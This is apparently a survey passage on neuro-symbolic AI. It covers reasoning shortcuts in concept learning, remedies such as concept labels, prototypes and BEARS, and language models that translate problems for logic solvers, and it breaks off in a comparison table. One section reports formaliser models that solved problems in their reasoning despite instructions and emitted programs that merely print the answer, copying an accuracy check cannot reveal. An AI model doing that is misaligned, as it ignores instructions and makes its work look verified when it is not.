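A network detects the two concepts, pedestrians and red lights, in the image, and the rule uses them to decide whether the car should stop. Suppose the network classifies every pedestrian as a red light. The car still stops for pedestrians, so the loss is already at its minimum and the labels provide no signal to correct the error.

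*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "reasoning shortcut" for cases where a network's final answers are right but its concepts don't mean what the designers intended. For example, a driving network may confuse pedestrians with red lights and still correctly stop for both. A network that recognises cows by the grass behind them will fail on a beach, but the driving network can be right about every scene as long as the rule stays the same. The error appears when somebody reuses it in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for people.

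| On the road | Network reports | Car | Ambulance in an emergency | Ambulance should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Goes | Goes | Go |
| Red light | Red light | Stops | Goes | Go |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stops | Goes | Stop |
| Both | Red light | Stops | Goes | Stop |

The shortcut also undermines two benefits people expect from explicit concepts. The car's explanation for stopping for a pedestrian will cite a red light that isn't there. And a formal proof that the car always stops when the network detects a pedestrian does not protect pedestrians the network classifies as something else.

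### Counting the possible readings

A reading specifies what the network reports in each of the four situations. When there is neither a red light nor a pedestrian, the network must report "neither", because any other report would make the car stop. In each of the other three situations, it can report any of the three combinations that lead to stopping. That makes

1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27

readings that fit every label, and only one is the intended reading. In 15 of the 27, the ambulance would drive on in at least one situation with a pedestrian in the road. Only four give it the right decision every time.

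The number of possible readings grows very quickly. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) explain in their overview of this research, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, that if M combinations of concepts lead to the same label, this number is multiplied by M^M. One of their examples adds green lights and lets the car go only if the light is green and there is no red light or pedestrian. Seven of the eight combinations now mean "stop", which allows 7^7 = 823,543 readings.

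Statisticians call something identifiable if enough data would determine it. Here the labels do not identify the concepts, because all 27 readings lead to the same decision in every situation. More images won't help, and neither will replacing DeepProbLog with semantic loss or Logic Tensor Networks. The number of readings that fit the labels depends on the rule, the situations in the training data, the training objective and what the network can learn, not on how the system handles the logic. The overview also shows that, under some technical assumptions, a system that predicts the labels perfectly must have learned the right concepts if only the intended reading fits those labels.

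Restricting each network's input may be enough to rule out the wrong concepts. Suppose a car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian, and one network receives only the view of the traffic light while another receives only the view of the road. When there is neither a red light nor a pedestrian, both must output "no". When the light is red and the road is empty, the car stops only if the first network outputs "yes". When there is a pedestrian but no red light, it stops only if the second does. The first network must therefore detect red lights and the second must detect pedestrians.

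The training data has to include those situations, though. If pedestrians appeared only at red lights, the second network could always report an empty road without causing a wrong decision. The rule matters too. Suppose the images show two digits, each 0 or 1, and the label states whether they differ. Even a network that processes one digit at a time can read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 and still get every label right.

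Developers can look for shortcuts before training a model. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) provides a program that counts them. When the label is whether an odd number of three digits are 1s, the program finds 24 shortcuts if the training data covers every combination and 192 if it contains only one example. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) instead examines whether the rules allow only one interpretation of the concepts. It traces the extra interpretations to symmetries, such as two concepts that can be swapped without changing any label.

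### Scores for actions and for concepts

Bortolotti and colleagues built rsbench, a benchmark suite that includes a task in which a system must choose whether to go, stop, turn left or turn right in computer-generated street scenes. They trained five systems and then tested them under the ambulance's rules. The table gives F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms, on a scale of 0 to 100.

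| System | Actions | Concepts | Actions under ambulance rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 80 | 49 | 62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 82 | 46 | 72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 60 | 61 | 45 |
| Ordinary network | 93 | 44 | 47 |
| CLIP-based network | 90 | 43 | 81 |

The concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts but has to learn how they determine the action. It received concept labels for about 700 images, while the other systems had only the correct actions. CLIP is a vision model that OpenAI trained in advance on captioned images.

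DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks chose most actions correctly despite poor concepts, and both did worse when the rules changed. The CLIP-based network did best under the new rules, but its result is hard to interpret. Neither it nor the ordinary network contains an explicit rule to replace, and Bortolotti and colleagues had to infer both networks' concepts from their internal activity, which adds noise. Pretraining did not prevent low concept scores in other tasks either. On a task about patterns of coloured shapes, the CLIP-based network scored 99 for its answers and 32 for its concepts.

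Results on real driving footage are similar. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a set of dashcam images with 21 concepts, using only the correct actions as labels. The model scored 71 for actions and 39 for concepts.

A pretrained model can avoid this kind of shortcut if it is not trained on the final answers. In *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026) prompted a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to name the objects in an image. A separate program then applied the rule exactly. They compared this system with vision-language models they had trained to answer directly, using sums, logic puzzles and coloured shapes. The trained models did well on images like those in training but failed on images with more objects. The system with the separate program was more accurate on those images in all three tasks.

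However, the program can't correct a concept that the model misidentifies. A larger model may make fewer such mistakes, since Chen and colleagues found that increasing a model's size improved its recognition of concepts, though not necessarily its reasoning.

*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* compares pretrained models with a network trained through a program that identifies leaves from their features. The researchers selected leaves that the trained network classified correctly and a pretrained model misclassified. People who looked at these leaves mostly disagreed with the features the trained network had reported, even though those features led to the right answer.

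In some cases the program was wrong, so only wrong features could produce the right answer. Driving rules can have the same problem. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) tested a stop rule based on six concepts and found that it matched the BDD-OIA labels on 97.1% of images. On the other images, training rewards a network for reporting concepts that differ from the annotations.

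### Labelling the concepts

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts as well as the actions. Marconato and colleagues tried this on BDD-OIA, with and without an entropy penalty, which discourages a network from relying on only a few concept values.

| DeepProbLog trained with | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Entropy penalty | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
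| Both | 68.3 | 61.7 |

Concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points but lowered the action score by three. A network trained only on concept labels scored 60.3 for concepts, so much of the remaining error probably comes from difficult images and from poor labels, especially for left turns.

Labels are expensive, and a limited number may have no effect on their own. Another test used a version of digit addition in which both digits are even or both are odd, with only 16 of the 100 possible pairs in the training data. Missing pairs allow shortcuts. If 0 appears only with 6, and 2 only with 8, a network can read both digits in the first pair as 3 and both in the second as 5, and still get both sums right.

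On this task, DeepProbLog scored 85 for its sums and 0.1 for the digits. Adding either some concept labels or the entropy penalty left the digit score at 0.1, but adding both raised it to 88. The digit score reached 96 when Marconato and colleagues also trained the network to redraw each image from its concepts, which discourages it from reading two different digits as the same one. Redrawing a whole street scene is much harder, and redrawing images would not stop a network from swapping two concepts consistently.

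Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, need as little as one labelled example per concept. Their network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the average list for a concept's labelled examples becomes its prototype. The network then assigns probabilities by distance:

P(concept) = e^(−d²) / (sum of e^(−d²) over the competing concepts)

where d is the distance from the image to a concept's prototype. If the only candidates are 3 and 8, with squared distances of 1 and 3, the probability of a 3 is e^(−1) / (e^(−1) + e^(−3)) = 0.88.

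An ordinary network learns from unlabelled images only through the rule, so a few labelled ones have little influence on how it classifies the rest. With prototypes, every adjustment also depends on how similar the image is to the labelled examples. DeepProbLog's concept score rose from 4 to 96 on the even-and-odd digit task and from 25 to 94 on the coloured shapes. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) also uses one labelled example per concept to choose between interpretations that fit the labels equally well.

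Prototypes work well when images of the same concept look alike, as digits do. "Obstacle" is harder because it covers objects as different as traffic cones and parked lorries. Andolfi and Giunchiglia report better concepts on BDD-OIA too, but the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues lists prototypes among the methods that failed to remove every shortcut on that dataset.

### Changing the tasks or the network

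Training on several tasks at once can rule out readings that fit only one of them. If the car's developers also had labels for what an ambulance should do in an emergency, only four of the 27 readings would fit both sets of labels. All four detect every pedestrian, but when a pedestrian is present they may report a red light that isn't there or miss one that is. A third task that depended only on the light would leave only the intended reading.

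In 2023 Marconato and colleagues tested this with three pairs of digits. DeepProbLog's concept score was 0 when it learned only to add them, 38 when it learned only to multiply them, and 99.8 when it learned both. Semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks also scored above 98 after learning both.

The extra task needs its own labels and has to distinguish the concepts that the network could confuse. The 2026 overview gives an example with only two pairs, 4 with 5 and 3 with 2. A network could read 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 and still get the correct sum of 9 and product of 20, although the overview states that only the intended reading gives the right sums and products. The training data would also need a pair such as 4 and 3 to rule that out.

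Another option, which requires no labels, is to add a missing rule. If the system has the rule that a traffic light can't be red and green at once, it can no longer report a pedestrian in front of a green light as a red light. But someone has to notice the ambiguity first, and some tasks, such as addition, already have a complete set of rules.

Processing each object separately, with either its own network or a shared one, fully prevented shortcuts when the training data covered every combination. Marconato and colleagues trained systems on digit addition until they had 30 of each type that nearly always gave the right sum. None of the systems that processed the digits separately had learned a shortcut, but among those that processed both digits together, 97% of the DeepProbLog systems, 83% of those using semantic loss and all the Logic Tensor Networks had.

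But separation did not help when combinations were missing. All the systems in the test with even and odd digits processed each digit separately, including the one that scored 0.1. Objects are also hard to separate in a street scene, because another program first has to find the traffic light and the pedestrian, and it may make mistakes.

How a system connects its network to the logic also affects how often it takes reasoning shortcuts. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) ties each output of the network to one logical statement. In tests with handwritten digits, this significantly reduced shortcuts compared with earlier methods that pass on a spread of probabilities.

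### Reporting doubt, and the dispute over independence

If no remedy removes every shortcut, a system can still report which of its concepts are doubtful. A method called BEARS trains a group of networks, usually five to ten, to fit the labels while making their concepts differ as much as possible. One network may mistake pedestrians for red lights while another does the reverse, so their average is uncertain about both. All of them have to classify green lights correctly to fit the labels, so the average stays confident about those.

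BEARS shows people which concepts not to trust and which to label first, but it doesn't remove any shortcuts, and it multiplies the computation needed for training. According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, choosing what to label this way reduces shortcuts with fewer labels than relying on the uncertainty of a single DeepProbLog-style network, which is often uninformative.

A single network often can't express this kind of doubt because many systems treat the concepts in an image as independent. Suppose an image has the label "stop", and nothing in the training data determines whether the object in it counts as a red light or a pedestrian. A suitably uncertain network would give a probability of 0.5 to "red light only" and 0.5 to "pedestrian only". If it has to treat the two concepts as independent, it can only give each of them 0.5, which also gives "neither" a probability of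 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With r as the probability of a red light and p as that of a pedestrian,

P(stop) = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − p)

This is 0.75 when r and p are both 0.5, and it reaches 1 only if at least one of them is 1. Training therefore pushes the network to become certain about at least one concept, even though the labels don't show which.

Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, proved that this overconfidence is a general effect. *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) disputes how much it matters. In its traffic-light experiment, a network that assumed independence learned to tell the situations apart, while a more general network, which could give any probability to each combination, tended to settle on a single answer. The paper attributes this to training constraints too vague to distinguish the situations,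 and compares it to reasoning shortcuts. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, replied by proving that a model which assumes independence can never represent uncertainty over certain combinations of concepts, so its probabilities can't show that it may have learned a shortcut.

The two sides partly address different questions. The traffic-light experiment shows that a network that assumes independence can learn the right concepts, while the proofs concern what such a network can output when the labels don't determine the concepts. The independence assumption doesn't create the shortcuts in the driving example, because a network that can represent any dependence between concepts still has all 27 readings available. Marra and colleagues add that independence is a modelling choice and that the proofs apply only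 to systems that make it. DeepProbLog's rules, for instance, can link concepts, as in the burglar alarm example.

Without the assumption, a network could give a separate probability to each of the four combinations of red light and pedestrian, but with 20 concepts it would need more than a million probabilities. A 2026 method called NeSyDM avoids this by filling in the concepts over several steps, so that later ones can depend on earlier ones. It trains only one network, and according to the overview, it matches or beats BEARS both on how well its confidence reflects its accuracy and on recognizing concepts in changed settings.

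## Language models that translate problems for a logic solver

A language model can translate a written problem into statements for a logic solver, much as the networks in the driving examples turn images into concepts for a set of rules. This translation, called formalisation, can fail in the same way as perception. If the statements don't match the situation, the solver can reason correctly from them and still give a wrong answer.

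*Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar design to answer questions about pictures. One network lists the objects in a picture with their shape, size, colour, material and position. Another turns the question into a short program, which an ordinary interpreter runs on the list of objects. For "what colour is the small cube?", the program would select the small objects, then the cubes among them, and report the colour.

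The system, NS-VQA, correctly answered 99.8% of the questions in CLEVR, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple solids, compared with 92.6% for people. It learned to write programs from only 270 worked examples, followed by trial and error on questions with known answers. With 90 examples it scored 74.4%. An earlier system often reached the right answer through a wrong program. With 9,000 examples, that system recovered half of the correct programs, while NS-VQA recovered nearly all. But a CLEVR picture contains every fact that its questions depend on, so we can learn little about common sense from these results.

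### Formalise, solve, revise, answer

Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, applied the idea to problems written in ordinary language. Their system works in four steps:

1. It formalises the problem. A language model receives the problem, a description of a formal language and a few examples, and writes out the facts, rules and question. "The blue book is to the right of the yellow book", on a shelf of five, becomes two variables with values from 1 to 5 and the condition blue > yellow.
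2. It runs a solver on these statements.
3. It revises statements that the solver can't run. The model receives the faulty statements with the solver's error message and tries again.
4. It turns the solver's result into an answer in ordinary words. If the statements still don't run, the language model answers the question itself by reasoning step by step.

Pan and colleagues chose the formal language and the solver for each test in advance. The table gives their results with GPT-4, without the revision step.

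| Test | GPT-4 reasoning in words | Logic-LM | Translations that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA (chains of rules about fictional characters) | 98.8% | 83.2% | 100% |
| ProofWriter (computer-generated facts and rules) | 68.1% | 79.7% | 99.0% |
| FOLIO (problems written by experts) | 70.6% | 78.9% | 79.9% |
| LogicalDeduction (putting objects in order) | 75.3% | 87.6% | 100% |
| AR-LSAT (law school admission tests) | 35.1% | 43.0% | 32.6% |

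Only a third of the AR-LSAT translations ran, so most of Logic-LM's answers there came from GPT-4's own reasoning. Every PrOntoQA translation ran, but Logic-LM did much worse than GPT-4 alone, probably because some translations followed the grammar but had the wrong meaning. Such mistakes produce no error message.

*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses a single formal language, first-order logic, which can express statements about all or some members of a group. A language model translates each problem ten times. For each translation, a theorem prover called Prover9 works out whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain. The system then takes a majority vote, ignoring translations that don't run.

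With GPT-4, LINC scored 98.3% on ProofWriter, 26 points more than GPT-4 scored when reasoning in words. When GPT-4 wrote the formulas but drew the conclusion itself, it did no better than when it answered directly, so the gain came from the prover. On FOLIO, whose language is more natural, LINC scored 72.5% and GPT-4 alone 75.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Logic-LM did better than GPT-4 alone on FOLIO, perhaps partly because it fell back on GPT-4's reasoning whenever a translation failed. StarCoder+, a much smaller model, gained 14 points on FOLIO with LINC.

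### The car wash as a planning problem

A planner is a solver that looks for actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. A language model could formalise the car wash question for it like this:

- Goal: the person and the car are both at the car wash.
- Start: the person and the car are both at home.
- Walking to a place moves the person there.
- Driving to a place moves the person and the car there, provided that both start from the same place.

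Planners assume that anything an action doesn't move stays where it is. The planner can therefore work out the result of each action and compare it with the goal:

| Action | Person | Car | Reaches the goal above | Reaches the goal "the person is at the car wash" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | Car wash | Home | No | Yes |
| Drive | Car wash | Car wash | Yes | Yes |

With the goal as written, the planner returns "drive", whatever the distance. If the language model leaves out the requirement that the car be there, both actions reach the goal, so the planner may return either one. If the translation also includes a preference for saving fuel, the planner returns "walk".

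The planner reasons correctly both times. It guarantees that the plan achieves the stated goal, but the common sense has to come from the goal itself, which the language model wrote. A model that recommends walking when asked directly could easily leave out the same requirement when it translates the problem. But having to write down a goal might also lead the model to include the requirement, as the task step in Jo's prompt seemed to do.

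The same gap exists in mathematics. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a system called Safe, which verifies reasoning steps with the proof checker Lean. Lean checks statements exactly, but a language model writes them.

If a premise is missing, a theorem prover would instead return "uncertain" when asked whether the person has to drive, because the conclusion no longer follows. Olausson and colleagues found errors of this kind in LINC. One problem states that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read *Walden*. The translation didn't include the fact that Harry is a person, so the prover couldn't derive that he gained knowledge. In another case, the model turned "Nazi German politician" into a single symbol, so the prover couldn't derive that the man was German.

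Because of these omissions, LINC often answered "uncertain". With GPT-4 on FOLIO, it did so 57% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-4 reasoning in words. When LINC answered "true" or "false", it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for GPT-4 alone. But it correctly identified only 60% of the conclusions that were definitely true or false, compared with 75% for GPT-4 alone. For advice about errands, a mistaken "uncertain" is better than a mistaken "walk", because the system can respond by looking for a missing premise or asking the user.

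The two methods also tended to fail on different questions. At least one was wrong on 74 questions, but both were wrong on only 21, and 16 of those 21 were ambiguous or faulty. A developer could run both methods and treat disagreement as a warning.

### Default rules and the Cyc proposal

First-order logic has no default rules, but answer set programming, a form of logic programming, has them built in. Two rules could cover short trips:

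short trip and not car needed → walk

goal is to wash the car → car needed

Here "not" means that the program can't show that the car is needed. For a short trip to get coffee, the program concludes "walk". If the goal of washing the car is added, it concludes that the car is needed and withdraws "walk". The solver looks for answer sets, which are sets of conclusions that fit all the rules and in which each conclusion has support from a rule. Conflicting defaults can produce several answer sets. Given the defaults about Quakers and Republicans, a solver can return one in which Nixon is a pacifist and another in which he isn't, which at least shows that the defaults conflict.

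Defaults make a missing premise harder to notice. If the language model leaves out the rule about washing the car, the program can't show that the car is needed, so it returns "walk" by default. A theorem prover without defaults would return "uncertain".

*A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes a system that searches for unstated premises in a separate step. For the question "Was Jackson Pollock trained by Leonardo da Vinci?", one language model works out which facts matter. Another turns them into code for Clingo, an answer set solver, which produces the answer. A person can therefore read the premises before the solver uses them. But the premises still come from a language model, and the Pollock question needs facts about two people's lives, not default rules that have exceptions.

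The premises could come from Cyc instead. In 2023, Gary Marcus and Cyc's founder, Douglas Lenat, proposed combining it with language models. According to Belle and Marcus's summary of the proposal, ideas from large hand-built collections like Cyc could help make generative models trustworthy. In the car wash example, a rule that a thing must be present to be washed could supply the premise missing from the translation, or contradict a model's recommendation to walk.

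The proposal addresses the right problem, since it adds knowledge that neither the user nor the language model has stated. But Bar-Hillel's problem of finding the relevant facts among millions would remain, and a language model would have to translate the question accurately into Cyc's expressive language. *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (2026) warns that a more expressive logic is not necessarily better if the model can't translate into it reliably.

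### Swapped nouns and irrelevant sentences

A prover works the same way whether a symbol is called "dog" or "x17", so a hybrid should be less sensitive to unusual wording. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann, 2025) tested this on 81 problems from FOLIO. In one version of the problems, people had replaced the main nouns with implausible ones without changing the logic, as if "all squirrels are mammals" became "all squirrels are vehicles". The table shows accuracy for five models.

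| Model | In words, original | In words, swapped | LINC, original | LINC, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 0.3 7B | 87.7% | 61.7% | 60.5% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 72.8% | 60.5% | 55.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.6% | 90.1% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 88.9% | 90.1% | 70.4% | 74.1% |

LINC's accuracy never changed significantly, while Mistral lost about 26 points and Llama just under 20 when they reasoned in words. The hybrid was more robust in this narrow sense, but it also started from a lower accuracy. Every model was more accurate without the prover, even on the swapped problems.

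Many of LINC's errors came from inconsistent translation. A model might use "CuteDog" in one statement and "Dog" in another without adding that a cute dog is a dog. When Bansal and colleagues had the models reason about each sentence before translating it, all five became more accurate on the full FOLIO validation set. Llama's accuracy rose from 58.3% to 68.1%, still below the 70.6% it scored by reasoning in words.

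Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*, changed the problems in other ways. They put irrelevant sentences in front of the premises, or negated a premise so that it contradicted common sense and reversed the answer. "All men are mortal", for instance, became "all men are immortal". These are their results for GPT-4o-mini, the strongest of seven models:

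| Change to the problem | Reasoning in words | Translation and prover |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 84% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia added | 80% | 82% |
| Logical statements added ("all dresses are clothes") | 81% | 73% |
| Obvious truths added ("true is not false") | 82% | 79% |
| A premise negated | 68% | 64% |

The logical statements were harmful because they look like premises, so the model tried to formalise them and often produced something the prover couldn't read. Hoppe and colleagues had the system guess at random when this happened, which exaggerates the loss. When a translation ran, the hybrid was usually more accurate than reasoning in words, so falling back on the model's own reasoning when it failed, as Logic-LM does, would probably have helped.

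Negated premises led to more translations that ran but had the wrong meaning, without causing more syntax errors. This is possibly because the models substituted more typical premises for the ones given. If so, the prover did not prevent this tendency from affecting the answers. The size of the drop is uncertain, since the set with negated premises is smaller and has a different balance of "yes" and "no" answers.

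The choice of notation also affected accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B scored 12 points higher on the original problems when it wrote them in a notation designed for theorem provers than when it used standard logical symbols, although both can express the same statements. Even neural provers, which use a neural network to search for a proof, are slightly sensitive to how a theorem is written. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (2026) rewrote formal theorems in equivalent ways, and one prover's success rate on its first attempt fell from 58.9% to 56.0%.

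### Longer proofs and larger problems

Solvers help most when the reasoning is long, because a longer proof doesn't give the language model more sentences to translate. On ProofWriter problems that needed up to five inference steps, GPT-4 alone did worse as the number of steps grew, while GPT-4 with LINC stayed close to 100%. Pan and colleagues also found that Logic-LM's lead over reasoning in words grew with the length of the proof.

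A problem with more sentences is harder to translate. If a model translates each clue of a puzzle correctly 97% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get all 20 clues right only 54% of the time. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with zebra puzzles, where clues such as "the cat's owner lives next to the teacher" determine who lives in which house. The table compares a small model, Qwen3-4B, with and without the paper's solver.

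| Possible solutions to the puzzle | Model alone | Model with solver |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 | 98.4% | 96.6% |
| Up to 1 million | 71.1% | 96.8% |
| Up to 10 billion | 6.5% | 83.0% |
| Up to 10^18 | 0% | 51.5% |

The solver helped a lot on large puzzles, but accuracy still fell by almost half. The comparison also favours the solver, because Skaisgiris and colleagues limited each model call to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). A version of Qwen3-4B trained to reason at length scored only 27.5% alone, probably because the limit cut its reasoning short, while a version that answers more directly scored 66.1%. Their system gave no advantage with the more direct version, scoring 65.7%.

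### What error messages can correct

Error messages from the solver mostly help language models correct syntax. When GPT-4 revised its translations of FOLIO problems in Logic-LM, the share that ran rose from 79.9% to 85.8%, but accuracy among those that ran fell from 80.4% to 79.9%. Hoppe and colleagues likewise found fewer syntax errors after feedback but no consistent gain in accuracy. In preliminary tests by Bansal and colleagues, more translations ran after revision, but accuracy fell.

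Skaisgiris and colleagues use a more informative check, based on the fact that a zebra puzzle has exactly one solution. If the solver finds none, the translation is too strict, and the system prompts the model to loosen a clue. If it finds several, the translation is too loose. This feedback raised Qwen3-4B's overall score from 82.6% to 84.9%, and the more direct version's score from 53.8% to 65.7%. The system still accepts a wrong translation if it has exactly one solution.

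This check could catch the omission in the car wash example. Without the requirement that the car be at the car wash, walking and driving both count as solutions, so the system would report that something is missing. But if the translation includes the preference for saving fuel, walking becomes the single best answer and the system gives no warning. Most everyday problems also have many acceptable solutions, so finding several isn't evidence of a mistake.

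### Models that solve the problem before translating it

Newer language models reason at length before they write a translation. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 translations by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B, and the reasoning that preceded them. The tasks were scheduling, planning trips to meet several people, solving zebra puzzles and stacking blocks.

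The model was instructed to leave the solving to the program, but in 85% of cases it tried out possible answers in its reasoning. These attempts used 24% of all the reasoning tokens. Most of this effort was redundant because the program usually worked out the answer again.

In 9% of the programs that ran, however, some or all of the answer came from the model's reasoning. Of these 163 programs, 47 just printed an answer that the model had already found. Most of the 47 came from GPT-OSS-120B on one task. When the model's answer was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed it was correct, whereas 32% of the 84 programs that did their own search found the correct answer. An ordinary accuracy test can't detect the copying when the answer is right.

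Telling the models not to solve the problem reduced this behaviour by only a quarter. Hiding the values reduced it by 97% without lowering accuracy. The model saw placeholders instead of details such as meeting times, and the program received the real values when it ran. Amonkar and colleagues didn't try this on everyday advice, but hiding "50 metres" might also keep the short distance from influencing how a model formalises the car wash question.

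These newer models still did worse on larger problems. From the smallest third to the largest, the share of correct programs fell from 70% to 51% for meeting problems and from 90% to 78% for zebra puzzles.

### Sending each question to the right solver

A general system also has to decide when to use a solver and which one. *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen, 2026) gives this decision to a router instead of the language model. The router replaces each word or symbol of a question with one of 12 classes, so that "calculate 4 + 3" becomes command, number, operator, number. Small automata then read these classes one at a time to check whether the sequence fits the pattern of a logic, algebra or arithmetic question. If one accepts it, the matching solver answers within about a hundredth of a second. The router sends all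 other questions to the language model as word problems.

The system ran on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, using Phi-4-mini, a model with 3.8 billion weights. The test had 100 questions, 25 of each kind. One comparison system had the model write a program for each question. Another, a tool-calling agent, gave the model the same solvers and let it choose among them.

| System | Arithmetic | Algebra | Logic | Word problems | Overall |
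|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router, 512 tokens for word problems | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 98.3% |
| Router, 30 tokens for word problems | 100% | 100% | 100% | 12% | 78.0% |
| Program-writing | 96% | 88% | 16% | 88% | 72.0% |
| Tool-calling agent | 95% | 76% | 59% | 5% | 58.7% |

More than half of the 40-point gap between the best router and the tool-calling agent comes from word problems, which no solver handled. The router's model had 512 tokens to reason, while the agent's model had to respond with a single tool call. On the other three kinds of question, where the choice of solver matters, the router scored 100% and the agent about 77%. The agent often didn't call the logic engine, and it wrote algebra calls the solver couldn't read.

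Very small models typically make these mistakes. Larger models are generally much better at choosing tools and writing valid calls, so a separate router has less to correct, though it could still save time and energy. The questions were also easy to sort, because each kind came from its own dataset with a distinctive form. Simple hand-written rules also sorted them perfectly, and the system scored 99.0% with those rules.

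Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that real questions may not fit any of their four kinds, and give common-sense reasoning as an example. The car wash question contains no equation or logical rule, so the router would probably send it to the language model, which would have to answer without a solver.

### Checkers in commercial use

Companies already sell solvers that check chatbots' answers. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers Automated Reasoning checks, which compare a chatbot's answers with a policy that a customer has turned into formal rules. For instance, a shop could check whether its returns policy allows a refund that its chatbot has promised.

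AWS's announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" and "provable assurance". Nobody seems to have published an independent test of the 99% figure. It describes the best case, and it doesn't show how often the checker approves a wrong answer, which a shop also needs to know.

The proof also begins only after several language models have translated the text into logic, according to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*. Customers set a confidence threshold for uncertain translations, and AWS tells them in *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* to test both the rules and the translation. If a shopper writes "I've had it about a month" and the rule allows returns within 30 days, the solver can apply the rule perfectly, but a language model must first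 convert "about a month" into a number.

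## Hybrids compared with larger neural models

A solver is worth adding only if a language model can't do the same job without it. Models keep improving, so a hybrid's advantage may disappear within a year.

The best-known argument for relying on that trend is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training by trial and error. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, Sutton argues that building researchers' knowledge of the subject into programs helped at first in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, but general methods that could use more computation eventually did better. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, for example, relied mainly on searching huge numbers of positions.

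Belle and Marcus reject the idea that "scaling is all you need". They argue that language models may do well on familiar tasks but struggle with slight variations. They cite 2025 studies from Apple and Salesforce in which models struggled to carry out procedures exactly, and conclude that a solver separate from the language model is unavoidable. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the studies are limited support for such a strong conclusion. Belle and Marcus consider hybrids probably necessary for reliable AI, but not sufficient.

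The two positions are partly compatible. Sutton objects to hand-written knowledge, but he names search and learning as methods that keep improving with more computation. Planners and theorem provers are search programs, so his argument counts against Cyc's millions of hand-written facts much more than against letting a language model call a solver.

Marra and colleagues make a narrower case for symbols, which they expect to be most useful for saving resources, enforcing constraints, certifying systems and explaining answers. They want researchers to report cost and environmental impact as well as accuracy. They doubt that academic researchers can usually compete with companies to build the next "killer app", because companies have far more data and computing power. Most of this case would hold even if the largest neural models were the most accurate on every test.

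### What a fair comparison has to equalise

A hybrid and its neural rival usually differ in more than the presence of symbols. Four other differences can decide the result:

- Data, including labels for intermediate concepts and any examples used in earlier training.
- Computation, both in training and in use. A limit on how long a model may reason can make a solver look better than it is.
- Hand-written knowledge. If a hybrid receives the rules of a puzzle, its rival should at least get them in its prompt.
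- Tools. A language model that can run code may be able to write its own search program.

The cleanest way to test a hybrid is to add or remove only the symbolic part of one model, keeping the questions and scoring the same. This isn't always possible. A hybrid's main advantage may be that it needs less data, and equalising the data would hide that. In such cases researchers have to report what each system received as well as how it scored.

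### Hybrids against their published rivals

Many published comparisons fall short of this. Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, examined 172 papers from leading conferences and journals between 2017 and 2024. They found that researchers often tested hybrids on artificial tasks designed to suit the new method, and they excluded those tasks from their own comparison. They compared the published scores of a hybrid and a neural rival on each of seven more realistic tests.

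| Task | Hybrid's score | Lead over neural rival |
|---|---|---|
| Finding relations between entities in a document | 77.9 | +10.8 |
| Checking factual claims | 70.3 | −20.0 |
| Detecting false news in text and images | 84.4 | −3.7 |
| Common sense about time (McTACO) | 69.0 | −10.5 |
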